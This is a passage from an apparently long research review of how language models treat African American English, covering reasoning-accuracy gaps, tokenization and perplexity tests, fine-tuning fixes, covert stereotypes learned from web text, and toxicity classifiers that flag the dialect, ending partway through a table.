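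Thirteen models answered an average of 59.7% of problems correctly in SAE and 52.9% in AAE. The gap was about 6 or 7 percentage points for programming, maths and logic, and 9 points for planning. Twelve of the 13 models did significantly worse in AAE. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which answered fewer than half of the problems correctly in either dialect.

GPT-4o had the largest gap, at 11.6 points, but about four-fifths of that came from the planning tasks, where its score fell from 78.3% in Standard English to 31.2% in AAE. With a prompt to think step by step, its planning score in AAE rose to 66.2% and its overall gap shrank to 4.3 points. This suggests that GPT-4o could understand many of the AAE problems it had failed, so unfamiliarity with the dialect does not fully explain its failures.

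Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, repeated the test on newer models. Yang rebuilt ReDial as a multiple-choice test of 1,200 problems and corrected errors such as "newman conway python_function", which should have read "newman conway sequence". The table shows results from both versions, with the models reasoning step by step.

| Model | Version of ReDial | Correct in SAE | Correct in AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
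| GPT-4o | original | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | original | 89.2% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | original | 86.8% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | original | 75.9% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | rebuilt | 73.7% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | rebuilt | 66.7% | 65.1% |
| Qwen 3 27B | rebuilt | 92.3% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | rebuilt | 91.1% | 88.0% |

Llama 3.1 70B had a similar gap on both versions, so the change of format probably didn't matter much. Better models have narrowed the gap in points but haven't closed it. GPT-5.5 got 12.0% of the problems wrong in AAE and 8.9% in SAE, a gap of 3 points, which means it made about a third more errors in AAE.

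Factors other than dialect may explain some of the gap. The SAE problems had been public for years, so models have probably seen some of them word for word, while the AAE versions were new. Rewriting can also make a problem less precise. Lin and colleagues found that one of the most typical AAE phrasings was "wrap it up" in place of "encode". A programmer who speaks AAE might well prefer "encode" too. Nobody has asked AAE speakers to solve both versions, so we can't compare the models' gap with a human one.

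Software can do the rewriting more cheaply. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) describes a set of 2,850 multiple-choice questions that a language model converted to AAE using 13 rules. One rule turns "get inside!" into "Get yo'ass inside!", which reflects how outsiders imagine the dialect more than how a person would ask a logic question. When Lin and colleagues inserted AAE grammar into their own problems by rule, scores fell further as they added more features, but never as far as with the human rewrites. Tests built by rule may therefore understate the gap, or the human writers may have changed more than grammar.

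### Do extra tokens cause the errors?

Tokenizers split AAE into slightly more tokens than SAE, but the difference seems too small to make a model misread a question. A tokenizer may have "building" as a single token but split "buildin'" into three. Yang measured the average number of tokens per word in the same matched tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used, with the tokenizers of seven models, from BERT and GPT-2 to GPT-5. The AAE tweets needed 0.07 more tokens per word than their SAE translations. This adds seven tokens to a 100-word message, which slightly raises the cost for anyone who pays by the token.

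Singapore English gives a further reason for doubt. *Multi-VALUE* (2022) presents software that rewrites SAE into other varieties of English, using grammatical rules that native speakers checked. RoBERTa scored 81.8 on a reading test with questions in SAE, 76.6 when the software rewrote the questions in AAE, and 68.8 when it rewrote them in Singapore English. Yet Yang found that text rewritten in Singapore English by the software took fewer tokens than the SAE original, probably because the dialect leaves out words that SAE requires. If token counts caused the errors, RoBERTa should have scored higher on Singapore English than on AAE.

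Yang also tested the tokenizer's effect directly. A model's vocabulary includes single characters, so it can process text one letter at a time without retraining. This removes the difference in how AAE and SAE words get split. Yang tested nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on ReDial this way. The accuracy gap grew in five and shrank in four, with no significant change overall. In 93% of the pairs, the models' predictions of what would come next were still more spread out, and so less certain, for the AAE version, whichever way the text was split.

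This shows that splitting words when the models are used does not cause most of the gap, but it can't rule out an effect during training. All nine models had learned English through their ordinary tokenizers. If "finna" was always split, they may have learned less about it than they would have from a whole token, and spelling the word out afterwards wouldn't fix that. Testing this would require training two models on the same text with different tokenizers.

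Yang also found that a simple classifier could identify a problem's dialect from the model's internal state, with at least 99% accuracy in normal use and at least 86% with the letter-by-letter input. This is not evidence of bias, because a model that handled both dialects perfectly would still have to distinguish them, if only to reply in the right one.

### Does worse prediction lead to worse answers?

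Models clearly do predict AAE worse. Yang measured the cross-entropy loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity and has the nat as its unit. Over nine models, the loss was about 0.56 nats higher for the AAE versions of the ReDial problems than for the SAE versions. Since

$$e^{0.56} \approx 1.75$$

the perplexity was about 1.75 times as high. All nine were base models, so this gap exists before any tuning on human feedback, which is what scarcity predicts. The figure probably overstates the effect of dialect alone, though, because a maths problem in AAE is an unusual text even among texts in AAE, and because of the models' likely familiarity with the SAE originals.

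If models gave wrong answers because they predict AAE less well, they should do about as badly on any text that is equally hard to predict. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding typing errors to the SAE problems until they were as hard for models to predict as the AAE versions. Llama 3.1 70B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 still did better on the misspelt SAE than on AAE, but the smallest of the three models tested did not.

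Yang got a similar result with other kinds of damage to the text. Deleting 15% of the characters raised perplexity to about 2.06 times its original level, while rewriting in AAE raised it to 1.65 times in the same comparison. But the AAE rewriting lowered the models' accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, and the noise and translations into other languages lowered it by only 0.04 to 1.23 points.

These comparisons make it unlikely that average difficulty of prediction explains the errors, but they are less conclusive about scarcity itself. The web is full of typing errors, so models have had a lot of training in ignoring them, but they may have had very little training on AAE phrasing. Random typing errors also tend to leave most of a problem's meaning intact, while the unfamiliar parts of an AAE sentence may carry the instruction. GPT-4o, for example, read "you gon' write a python function"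 as a statement about the future when the writer meant it as a command. Misreading one such phrase can ruin an answer, even if the phrase hardly changes the text's average perplexity.

The noise results are also odd. The procedure, as Yang describes it, deletes digits as readily as letters, which should make many maths problems impossible to solve, yet accuracy hardly fell. It may have held up because the answer options gave the models enough help, or because the models had seen the problems in training. If that exposure helped, the noise test understates how much unfamiliar wording lowers accuracy, since a damaged copy of a famous problem is still closer to the original than a new rewrite in AAE is.

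Lin and colleagues also told models to rephrase each problem in SAE before answering it. This raised scores, though not to the level of the original SAE problems, and required longer answers. Either the models mistranslated some of the AAE, or the human rewriting had already lost something that translation could not restore.

### What the training gradients show

Yang's most striking claim concerns training itself. When a model trains on a text, it calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and amount to adjust each of its parameters so that it would predict the text better. Two texts with similar gradients would teach the model similar things. Yang compared gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they have no direction in common. (The full gradients have billions of entries, so Yang compressed each one to 8,192 numbers in a way that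 roughly preserves the similarities.)

Yang found that gradients were less similar between the SAE and AAE versions of the same problem (0.35 on average) than between unrelated problems in SAE (0.57). Yang concludes that a change of dialect disturbs the training signal more than a change of content does.

The same comparison for damaged SAE text puts this in a different light.

| What Yang compared with an SAE problem | Average similarity of gradients |
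|---|---|
| An unrelated SAE problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters swapped for others | 0.50 |
| The same problem with random characters inserted (5%) | 0.47 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same problem with random capital letters | 0.34 |
| The same problem with every other letter capitalised | 0.29 |

Every altered copy of a problem is less similar to the original than an unrelated problem is, even when only one character in 20 has changed. Random capitals, which don't change the wording, reduce similarity about as much as AAE does. So the measure mostly reflects spelling and style. The high baseline probably comes from what the SAE problems have in common, since they are all tidy benchmark questions and many use the same stock phrases. Those phrases strongly influence a gradient averaged over every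 token in a problem.

Yang does not report two comparisons that would help to isolate the effect of dialect. The first is between unrelated problems that are both in AAE. If their similarity were also near 0.57, SAE would have no special status, and the result would only mean that texts in the same style resemble each other. The second is between an SAE problem and a different problem in AAE. If their similarity were well below 0.35, it would mean that shared content makes the matched pairs more similar.

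It is also unclear whether the gradients are related to the wrong answers. Across all nine models, the similarity between the gradients for the two versions of a problem had almost no correlation with whether a model solved both (−0.013), although the correlation was weakly negative in some models and weakly positive in others. The experiment therefore adds little evidence about causes beyond the finding that models predict AAE worse.

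Yang acknowledges that the study trained no models and so can't identify when in training the gap arises. Its conclusion that the bias accumulates at every stage is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. Yang found differences in every experiment, but a single deficit from pretraining could produce all of them without growing in later stages.

### Does adding dialect text close the gap?

If scarcity is the cause, adding AAE to the training data should help. *Multi-VALUE* reports the clearest success. It used its own software to rewrite a reading test's training questions in AAE, then fine-tuned RoBERTa and BERT on them.

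| Model and training questions | Score on SAE questions | Score on AAE questions |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, SAE | 81.8 | 76.6 |
| RoBERTa, AAE | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| BERT, SAE | 77.2 | 71.2 |
| BERT, AAE | 76.1 | 75.3 |

RoBERTa's gap almost vanished, and its SAE score barely fell. But the same software produced the AAE questions for training and testing, so the model may have learned the software's patterns more than the dialect. Much of the improvement also didn't require AAE. Training on Appalachian English raised RoBERTa's AAE score to 79.6, two-thirds of the way to its score after training on AAE, and training on Indian English raised it to 79.2. These dialects share some features with AAE, and training on any non-standard grammar may make a model less dependent on standard grammar.

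The researchers checked some results against questions that native speakers had corrected, but only for Chicano and Indian English. Training on the software's Indian English raised RoBERTa's score on the corrected Indian English questions from 77.7 to 80.5, so the benefit is not purely an artefact. *VALUE* (2022), which describes an earlier version of the method, reports that training on both SAE and rule-made AAE usually gave the best results on a set of language tasks. Such gains can look very large when training and test data come from the same generator. In *DialectLLM* (2026), fine-tuning on the paper's synthetic dialogues in various English dialects raised accuracy on its own benchmark from 30% to about 90%.

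Training on real AAE has produced much smaller gains. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters tended to continue AAE tweets in SAE. The researchers fine-tuned each model on up to 7,000 pairs of tweets using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Perplexity on AAE fell by only 2.0% to 8.8%. For Microsoft's Phi-4, it fell from 123.9 to 113.0, compared with a perplexity of about 27 on SAE. This contrast is inflated because another language model wrote the SAE versions, and text written by one model is easy for others to predict. The fine-tuned models were also 6 to 12 percentage points more likely to choose an AAE continuation for an AAE tweet.

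A method that required no training worked better than fine-tuning. The researchers measured the average difference in a model's internal state between the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet, then added that difference to the state while the model was running. This raised the rate at which models chose AAE continuations by 18 to 24 points. It also made their sentiment labels more consistent. Phi-4 gave both versions of a tweet the same label (positive, negative or neutral) 74% of the time before any change, 78% after fine-tuning and 86% with the added difference.

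That is hard to explain if the models had simply never learned enough AAE, since the adjustment gave them no new examples of it. It suggests they have learned more of the dialect than they normally use. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* supports this. Researchers gave models 100 excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers and asked about five grammatical features, including habitual "be" and the absent copula. With reasoning enabled, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found on average 98% of the excerpts that contained a given feature, and it was right 85% of the time when it reported one. Without reasoning it still found 91%, but nearly half of its reports were wrong. When the researchers asked it to continue the conversations, it used less AAE with reasoning than without. The small amount of AAE in its training data was evidently enough to teach it the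 rules, but not enough, or not the right kind, to make it use them.

The kind of text may matter more than the amount. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained nine models on 30 million extra tokens of Québec French, another dialect that standard text overshadows. They then tested whether the models could match regional expressions to their meanings. The model that gained most went from 27.5% to 35.7% after training on formal text, but only to 28.2% after training on forums, social media and transcribed speech. Informal text alone made eight of the nine models worse. Doubling the amount of mixed text added 0.1 points. Most of the benefit came from old novels and other literature. Removing these improved the model's perplexity on Québec French from 15.9 to 10.5, but lowered its score on expressions from 33.7% to 28.3%. A developer who added AAE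 tweets to a corpus and measured only perplexity could easily misjudge how well the model understood AAE. However, Québec French has an official written tradition that AAE lacks, so the advantage of literature may not carry over.

Extra dialect text can also do harm. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three models further on 20 million tokens from 18 national and regional varieties of English, not including AAE. Scores on a test in AAE generated by rules fell by 4 to 11 points, and scores on the SAE version fell as well. Ordinary fine-tuning afterwards raised Qwen 3's AAE score to 65.6, above its original 56.1, but left Llama 3.1 about level with its original score and Gemma 3 some 9 points below. The gap between SAE and AAE scores narrowed in all three models, partly because the SAE scores had dropped. No model got the fine-tuning without the dialect text, so it is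 impossible to tell which of them was responsible for the final results.

*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding original AAE sources to training data but doesn't test the idea. It also warns that this could mean taking Black writers' work without credit or payment. None of these studies ran the decisive experiment, which would be to pretrain one model twice, changing only the share of real AAE in the text, and then test both versions on ReDial.

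### Which penalties fit the explanation?

Scarcity fits the comprehension gap best, because models also have trouble with other unfamiliar dialects. In the tests from *Multi-VALUE*, RoBERTa lost 0.3 points on Chicano English, 2.7 on Appalachian English, 5.2 on AAE, 5.7 on Indian English and 13.0 on Singapore English. These losses roughly follow grammatical distance from SAE, since Chicano English has few common features that SAE lacks and Singapore English has many. A model can misread a dialect without having learned contempt for its speakers. Scarcity explains the remaining errors on ReDial less well, because AAE lowers performance there more than other text that is just as hard to predict.

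Scarcity mostly fails to explain covert stereotypes. It can't be the source of their content, and the larger models in the *Nature* study were more prejudiced even though they predicted AAE better. Scarcity might still make the stereotypes worse by leaving a model with few ordinary examples of AAE to counterbalance text that mocks it.

It is harder to tell whether scarcity explains the score penalty. Misreading alone should raise some scores and lower others, and models are often inconsistent in this way. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, four of the six models changed their sentiment label for 13% to 21% of tweets when the dialect changed, even among tweets whose label stayed the same when software translated them into SAE and back into AAE. Scarcity could lower AAE scores overall if a scoring model had learned to treat predictable text as good, because AAE would be less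 predictable to it. But detectors that call harmless AAE posts hateful have usually learned from examples that people labelled, and those labels could be biased even if AAE were as common in the training data as SAE.

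## Do models learn stereotypes about the speakers from web text?

Any stereotypes a base model has about speakers must come from its training text, since it has nothing else to learn from. It is less clear whether they come from contempt for AAE speakers in particular or from a more general tendency to look down on careless, casual or working-class writing. The evidence suggests that at least part of the effect is specific to AAE. But the effect varies a lot between models, and the retraining experiments that link a bias most directly to its source studied gender bias.

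### The hypothesis

Hofmann and colleagues propose that models learn covert stereotypes from web pages that express contempt for AAE speakers, including pages that use mock Ebonics. They suggest that filters and human feedback remove much of the open racism but leave these covert stereotypes.

A model can learn this association from pages that never state it as a general claim. Suppose someone on a forum quotes a post in AAE and calls its writer ignorant. During training, the model will predict this page slightly better if it raises the probability of "ignorant" after AAE. If many pages follow the same pattern, the model will also raise that probability after a harmless AAE tweet about a bad dream. Parodies could have a similar effect, since their authors portray AAE-speaking characters as lazy or stupid.

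The claim about filters fits some of the paper's results better than others. T5 was trained on C4, which uses a block list to remove pages with slurs. When Black people were mentioned explicitly, the adjectives T5 linked to them most strongly were "radical", "passionate", "musical", "artistic" and "ambitious". GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit, with no such block list, and its adjectives were "dirty", "suspicious", "radical", "persistent" and "aggressive". Neither model was trained on human feedback, so filtering could explain the difference. But RoBERTa's training data included an open recreation of GPT-2's corpus, and RoBERTa's adjectives were almost as favourable as T5's. People may write more politely about Black people when they mention race, which would make overt stereotypes milder than covert ones even without a filter.

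Overt stereotypes can be negative too. *Aligning to What?* (2025) repeated the probe and found that, when African Americans were named explicitly, the traits models linked to them were unfavourable on average in every model tested.

### What the AAE in C4 looks like

If models learn stereotypes about AAE speakers from web text, their training data should contain AAE in demeaning contexts. The three AAE speakers who checked C4 for Deas and colleagues also judged whether each text with AAE features probably came from a native speaker and whether it reinforced stereotypes about the dialect or its speakers.

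The readers thought native speakers were unlikely to have written 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features. They thought 70% of those weren't written by a human at all, so only about 15% of the texts with AAE features looked like human imitations of the dialect. Some of these imitations came from company accounts that borrow AAE for advertising, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below". Others were forum posts that exaggerate its features, as in "Dat be that real deal Hip Hop!" The readers may also have doubted some genuine texts. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people judged 21% of human-written AAE texts to be unnatural or probably not human.

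The readers said that 24.5% of the texts in C4 reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed on which ones no more than chance would predict. Their agreement score was −0.021, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored 0.619 on whether a native speaker had written a text, so carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement. People with the same dialect and similar training can disagree about what counts as a harmful stereotype. The 24.5% is therefore weak evidence of how much of the text demeans AAE speakers. Many of the texts that readers considered inappropriate or stereotyped contained disguised swear words, and some readers may have objected mainly to the swearing. The share of texts judged to reinforce stereotypes was higher before the block list was applied, so the filter removed some of this material.

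Models could learn a different kind of association from hip hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues checked whether the pages picked out by the dialect classifier shared any eight-token strings with a large collection of lyrics. They found such strings in nearly 15% of the pages before the block list was applied and in 12% of those that remained afterwards. The true share of pages with lyrics could be higher, because the search misses altered spellings and songs outside the collection, or lower, because eight tokens may be only five or six words and some strings that short are common phrases.

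Lyrics are a narrow sample of how AAE speakers use language, though they are not mockery. A model that sees AAE mostly in songs could easily connect the dialect with music, which would help explain why "singer" and "musician" were among the jobs that models linked to AAE. Lyrics are a less obvious source for the associations with "lazy" or "dirty".

This sample may leave out the pages that matter most to the hypothesis, because the dialect classifier tends to miss a line or two of AAE on a page of SAE. It would probably miss a newspaper column that quotes bad AAE to ridicule it, or a long comment thread in which people make fun of one post.

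### Does any unusual text have the same effect?

Hofmann and colleagues used matched guise probing to test whether models react badly to any departure from SAE. If they do, typing errors and other dialects should evoke the same traits as AAE. The researchers summarised each result as a stereotype strength: the average association score for the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype minus the average for the other adjectives. At a strength of 0.10, the stereotyped adjectives become about 10% more likely relative to the rest.

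| Text compared with SAE | Average | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets in AAE | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.142 | 0.073 |
| SAE tweets with random errors | 0.048 | 0.065 | 0.089 | 0.010 |
| Stories in AAE | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.053 | 0.016 |
| Stories in Appalachian English | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| Stories in Indian English | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.046 | −0.015 |
| Short sentences with habitual "be" | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.183 | 0.110 |
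| Short sentences with "finna" | 0.070 | 0.037 | 0.230 | 0.023 |

Software added the random errors to about a quarter of the words in the SAE tweets by inserting, deleting or replacing whole words or single characters. For example, "have to be harder" became "have to bWe harder". GPT-2 predicted the damaged tweets much worse than the AAE ones, with an average perplexity of 882 against 339. RoBERTa and T5 showed the same pattern on a related measure. Yet the damaged tweets evoked the stereotype only half as strongly as AAE did. This is the best evidence that unfamiliarity alone doesn't produce the covert stereotypes.

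But half is still a lot. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the errors have some effect because they sometimes resemble AAE, for example when the software deletes "is" or the final "g" of a word in "-ing". Such coincidences must be rare. If the software chose evenly among the types of change, it deleted only about one word in 24, so it left nearly every "is" in place. It seems more likely that models associate messy text in general with lazy or ignorant writers. This reaction could account for as much as two-thirds of the effect of AAE in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and about a seventh in T5. These shares may be too high, because the damaged tweets are much messier than the AAE ones.

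To compare AAE with other dialects, software rewrote 226 short passages from a reading test in AAE, Appalachian English and Indian English. AAE had the strongest average effect, Appalachian English was in between, and the average effect of Indian English was not statistically significant. The stereotype hypothesis predicts this result for Appalachian English, which shares features such as "ain't" with AAE and whose speakers also face stereotypes about their intelligence. However, Appalachian English is closer to SAE than AAE is, and in the *Multi-VALUE* tests it lowered RoBERTa's score only about half as much. The weaker stereotypes for Appalachian English may only reflect the smaller number of changes to the text.

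Indian English is a better control because it lowered RoBERTa's score slightly more than AAE did. GPT-2 and T5 showed little or no stereotyping of it, but RoBERTa stereotyped it nearly as strongly as AAE, as we would expect from a model that responds badly to any unfamiliar English. T5's results are not much use here, since even AAE had no statistically significant effect on it in this test. This experiment therefore provides weaker evidence that the prejudice is specific to AAE than the averages suggest.

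Models may also learn stereotypes about speakers of other dialects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Bui and colleagues in which models attached more negative traits to certain German dialects than to Standard German. If web text is the source, models should associate each dialect with whatever people write about its speakers.

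### Testing one feature at a time

The cleanest comparisons come from short sentences that differ in a single feature. Of the eight features Hofmann and colleagues tested, habitual "be" had the strongest effect. "She be drinking" scored 0.111 relative to "she's usually drinking". "Ain't" and "-in", which are common in many kinds of casual English, scored about half as much (0.054 and 0.049). Habitual "be" is one of the features most specific to AAE, so it makes sense that it would evoke the stereotype most strongly if the models had learned that stereotype from text about AAE speakers.

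All eight features evoked the stereotype on average. The researchers tested each one on three model families, and four of the 24 results, including the effect of "finna" on T5, were not statistically significant.

They also compared "finna" with "fixin to", a Southern phrase with the same meaning. "Finna" scored 0.070 and "fixin to" 0.033, so models seem to respond to who uses a word as well as to whether it is standard. This result is tentative because two of the ten models, both versions of RoBERTa, contribute about two-thirds of the average for "finna". "She finna help" also lacks a copula, and omitting the copula had its own effect (0.058). If the "fixin to" sentences kept the copula, its absence from the "finna" sentences could explain the whole difference.

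The last of these tests used a mistake that isn't a feature of AAE, "he am going" for "he is going". It scored −0.005, which is no different from zero, so bad grammar alone doesn't evoke the stereotype. Habitual "be" scored much higher, but comparing the two is slightly unfair. The closest AAE feature to "he am" is the missing "-s" in "she sing", which also breaks the SAE rule that a verb must agree with its subject, and it scored only 0.013.

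Of these experiments, only the density test included GPT-3.5. Every model family tested had stronger stereotypes when software added at least three AAE features to a sentence than when it added one (0.069 against 0.029 on average). This is good evidence that the features themselves cause the effect, but it doesn't show why, since each added feature makes a sentence both more like AAE and less like SAE.

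The other controls were run only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which all date from 2020 or earlier. Newer models still treat AAE worse, but they may not respond to the controls in the same way. Kondapally and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini to rate tweets from the same 2,019 matched pairs on 12 traits. The models tended to rate the AAE versions as less intelligent, polite and articulate, and as more aggressive. The gap was wider when the two versions appeared side by side. However, the models were asked to rate the content of the tweet instead of the person who wrote it, so the results may reflect a score penalty as much as a covert stereotype.

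### Larger models have stronger stereotypes

If poor prediction of AAE caused the stereotypes, they should weaken as models get larger and predict AAE better. Hofmann and colleagues mostly found the opposite.

| Model | Perplexity, AAE / SAE | Covert stereotype strength |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 460 / 141 | 0.087 |
| GPT-2, largest | 296 / 96 | 0.089 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 80 / 17 | 0.118 |
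| RoBERTa, larger | 45 / 12 | 0.166 |
| T5, smallest | 89 / 32 | 0.005 |
| T5, largest | 21 / 10 | 0.113 |
| GPT-3.5 | 268 / 143 | 0.187 |

Perplexities are comparable only within a model family, because RoBERTa and T5 need a different version of the measure. The clearest result comes from T5, whose different sizes were trained on the same data. The gap between how well T5 predicted SAE and AAE was much smaller in the largest model than in the smallest, yet the largest had a strong covert stereotype and the smallest had almost none. A very small model may not be able to learn such a subtle association.

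GPT-2 doesn't fit the trend, since its largest version is about 13 times the size of its smallest but its stereotypes are hardly any stronger. GPT-3.5 has the highest score, but it is the only model in the paper's top size class, and it was also trained on different data and tuned with human feedback. The feedback is probably not the main reason, since GPT-3, which is about the same size but wasn't tuned this way, scored 0.153.

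A less worrying explanation for the trend is that larger models may react more sharply to any change in wording. This would increase the measured strength of a stereotype even if the models had learned nothing more about AAE speakers. Repeating the random-error test at each model size would help to settle this. If the effect of the errors grew as fast as the effect of AAE, greater sensitivity would be the better explanation.

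### Race, class or plain negativity?

The topics of the tweets probably aren't the main cause of the stereotypes, because the models' adjectives agreed with the 1933 list more closely when the AAE and SAE tweets had the same meaning (0.383) than when they were unrelated (0.284).

Formality is harder to rule out as an explanation. The people who translated the AAE tweets into SAE also changed "cus" to "because" and added punctuation, so the SAE versions are often more formal. The test of "finna" largely avoids this problem because it compares "she finna help" with "she's gonna help", which is also casual. GPT-2 and RoBERTa still showed the stereotype in this test.

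Class could well explain part of the effect. In the alibi experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, listeners also judged the speaker to be more working-class when the alibi was in AAE. A model that had learned negative stereotypes about poor people in general could associate "dirty" and "lazy" with AAE without associating either word with race. The weaker stereotyping of Appalachian English would also fit this explanation. But class is a weak explanation for the association between AAE and singers and musicians, which matches a familiar stereotype about African Americans.

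Models may also be linking AAE to almost anything negative. Across the 37 adjectives, the less favourable a word was, the more strongly the models tended to link it to AAE (a rank correlation of −0.637). People's answers about African Americans in 2012 show no such pattern. This makes the models' resemblance to the 1933 list less useful for tracing causes. Three of that list's top five words were insults, so a model that linked AAE to insults of any kind would match it more closely than the milder 2012 list.

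Negativity can't be the whole explanation, because no model had "cruel", one of the least favourable words, in its covert top five. Some of the stereotypes are also more recent. Of the five adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly to AAE, only "ignorant" was in the 1933 top five, while "loud" and "aggressive" were in the 2012 one. "Stupid" was missing from the top five for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 still showed the older stereotype about intelligence. When the researchers made it choose between a high and a low IQ for the writer, it chose the low one for 36.7% of AAE texts and 16.1% of SAE texts.

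### Tracing a bias to its text

All these tests examine finished models. Researchers who study gender and overt racial bias have also compared models with their training data, and in some cases changed the data.

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, searched the open corpus Dolma for 220 occupations and counted the male and female words in the same sentences. Only 28 appeared more often with female words. They then had OLMo 7B, a base model trained on Dolma, write about people in those jobs. Its text closely followed the pattern in the corpus but underrepresented women slightly more than the corpus did. The correlation is more convincing than most because the model could only have learned about these jobs from Dolma, but it doesn't show which pages had the most influence.

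Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, applied a similar idea to several kinds of bias. Their tests use pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair, they used pointwise mutual information to measure how strongly the corpus connects the group $u$ with each adjective $v$:

$$\text{PMI}(u,v) = \log\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

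The value is positive if the two words appear together more often than they would by chance. The model tended to favour the stereotyped wording more strongly where the corpus did. This relationship appeared very early in training, and in one OLMo model most of the bias developed within the first 7% of pretraining. The timing suggests that models learn stereotypes along with the ordinary word associations they need for fluent text.

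Developers may not be able to avoid racial stereotypes by leaving out one part of the web. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data, which ranged from C4 to FineWeb-Edu. The models preferred the racially stereotyped sentence in 51% to 59% of pairs on one benchmark and 54% to 62% on another. On both, 50% would mean no preference. Removing Reddit from one corpus raised the race score on one benchmark and lowered it on the other.

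Some of these differences may even be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten smaller models with the same training data but different random starting points. On the first benchmark, their race scores varied about as much as those of the 25 models with different data (standard deviations of 2.25 and 2.28 percentage points). Either racial stereotypes are so widespread on the web that no single source matters much, or these benchmarks are too crude to detect the difference.

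Counting words this way works because the text names the group. It would be much harder with dialect, because people who write in AAE seldom label it, and the insult may come from someone else in the next comment. A researcher would have to detect short passages of AAE inside longer texts and then count what other people wrote about them.

Changing the text and retraining gives more direct evidence. *Pythia* (2023) describes a set of models whose training others can repeat exactly. The researchers replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of the training data, or the last 21% in one case, and retrained the models from that point. Gender bias fell at every model size, and the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Before the change, the larger models had more gender bias, much as the larger models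 in the dialect study tended to have stronger covert stereotypes.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, used a more targeted version of this method, swapping pronouns only in documents that mentioned the professions in their test. This also reduced gender bias, but their results show that the words they changed were not its only cause.

These experiments make it plausible that altering the text around AAE would alter the stereotypes, but they don't show how much, or which text to alter. Software can swap "he" for "she" using a list of words, but deciding whether a text mocks a dialect takes judgement, and the readers who worked with Deas and colleagues could not agree on which texts reinforced stereotypes. A researcher could avoid having to judge texts by using software to rewrite a random selection of ordinary SAE pages in AAE, so that the dialect appeared in recipes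 and product reviews as well as in jokes. If matched guise probing then showed weaker stereotypes, the contexts in which AAE appears would be a likely cause. But the rewritten pages would also make AAE less scarce, which could explain the result instead. To separate the two explanations, the researcher would need a second model trained with just as much added AAE, all of it in demeaning contexts, and few developers would want to train one.

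## How do human labels come to mark the dialect as offensive?

Classifiers that detect offensive language learn to penalise AAE from tweets labelled by people, and vocabulary seems to contribute more to the problem than grammar. Many AAE speakers use swear words and a reclaimed racial slur in friendly ways, but the people who label tweets usually judge these words without knowing who wrote them. Researchers also search for offensive words when they collect tweets, so the AAE in their datasets is far from typical. Prejudice among the labellers may add to the bias, but its measured effect is small.

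Researchers call hateful, abusive or rude language "toxic". A toxicity classifier is a model that learns from human labels to predict whether a text is toxic.

### How researchers found the bias

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two datasets that many researchers then used to train classifiers. The Davidson dataset, from 2017, has about 25,000 tweets, collected by searching for terms in Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech terms. The Founta dataset, from 2018, has about 100,000 tweets and combines a random sample with tweets chosen because they contained Hatebase terms and had a negative tone. Crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, labelled both datasets.

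Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with the classifier from Blodgett and colleagues. The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the Davidson dataset (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the Founta dataset (0.35). They trained a toxicity classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets that crowdworkers had considered harmless. The Davidson classifier called 46.3% of the harmless AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of the harmless white-aligned ones. The Founta classifier called 26.0% of the AAE tweets and 4.5% of the white-aligned ones abusive. The bias also appeared in tweets by people who had reported their own race, a comparison that didn't rely on estimated dialect. The Davidson classifier gave tweets by Black authors an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, and tweets by white authors 13.5%.

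Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the pattern in five datasets. They trained a simple classifier on each dataset and ran it on tweets by users whose vocabulary was strongly African American or strongly white-aligned. The table shows how often each classifier applied one of its negative labels.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Label | AAE-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
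|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem | Feminist and anti-racist activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson | Crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck | Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
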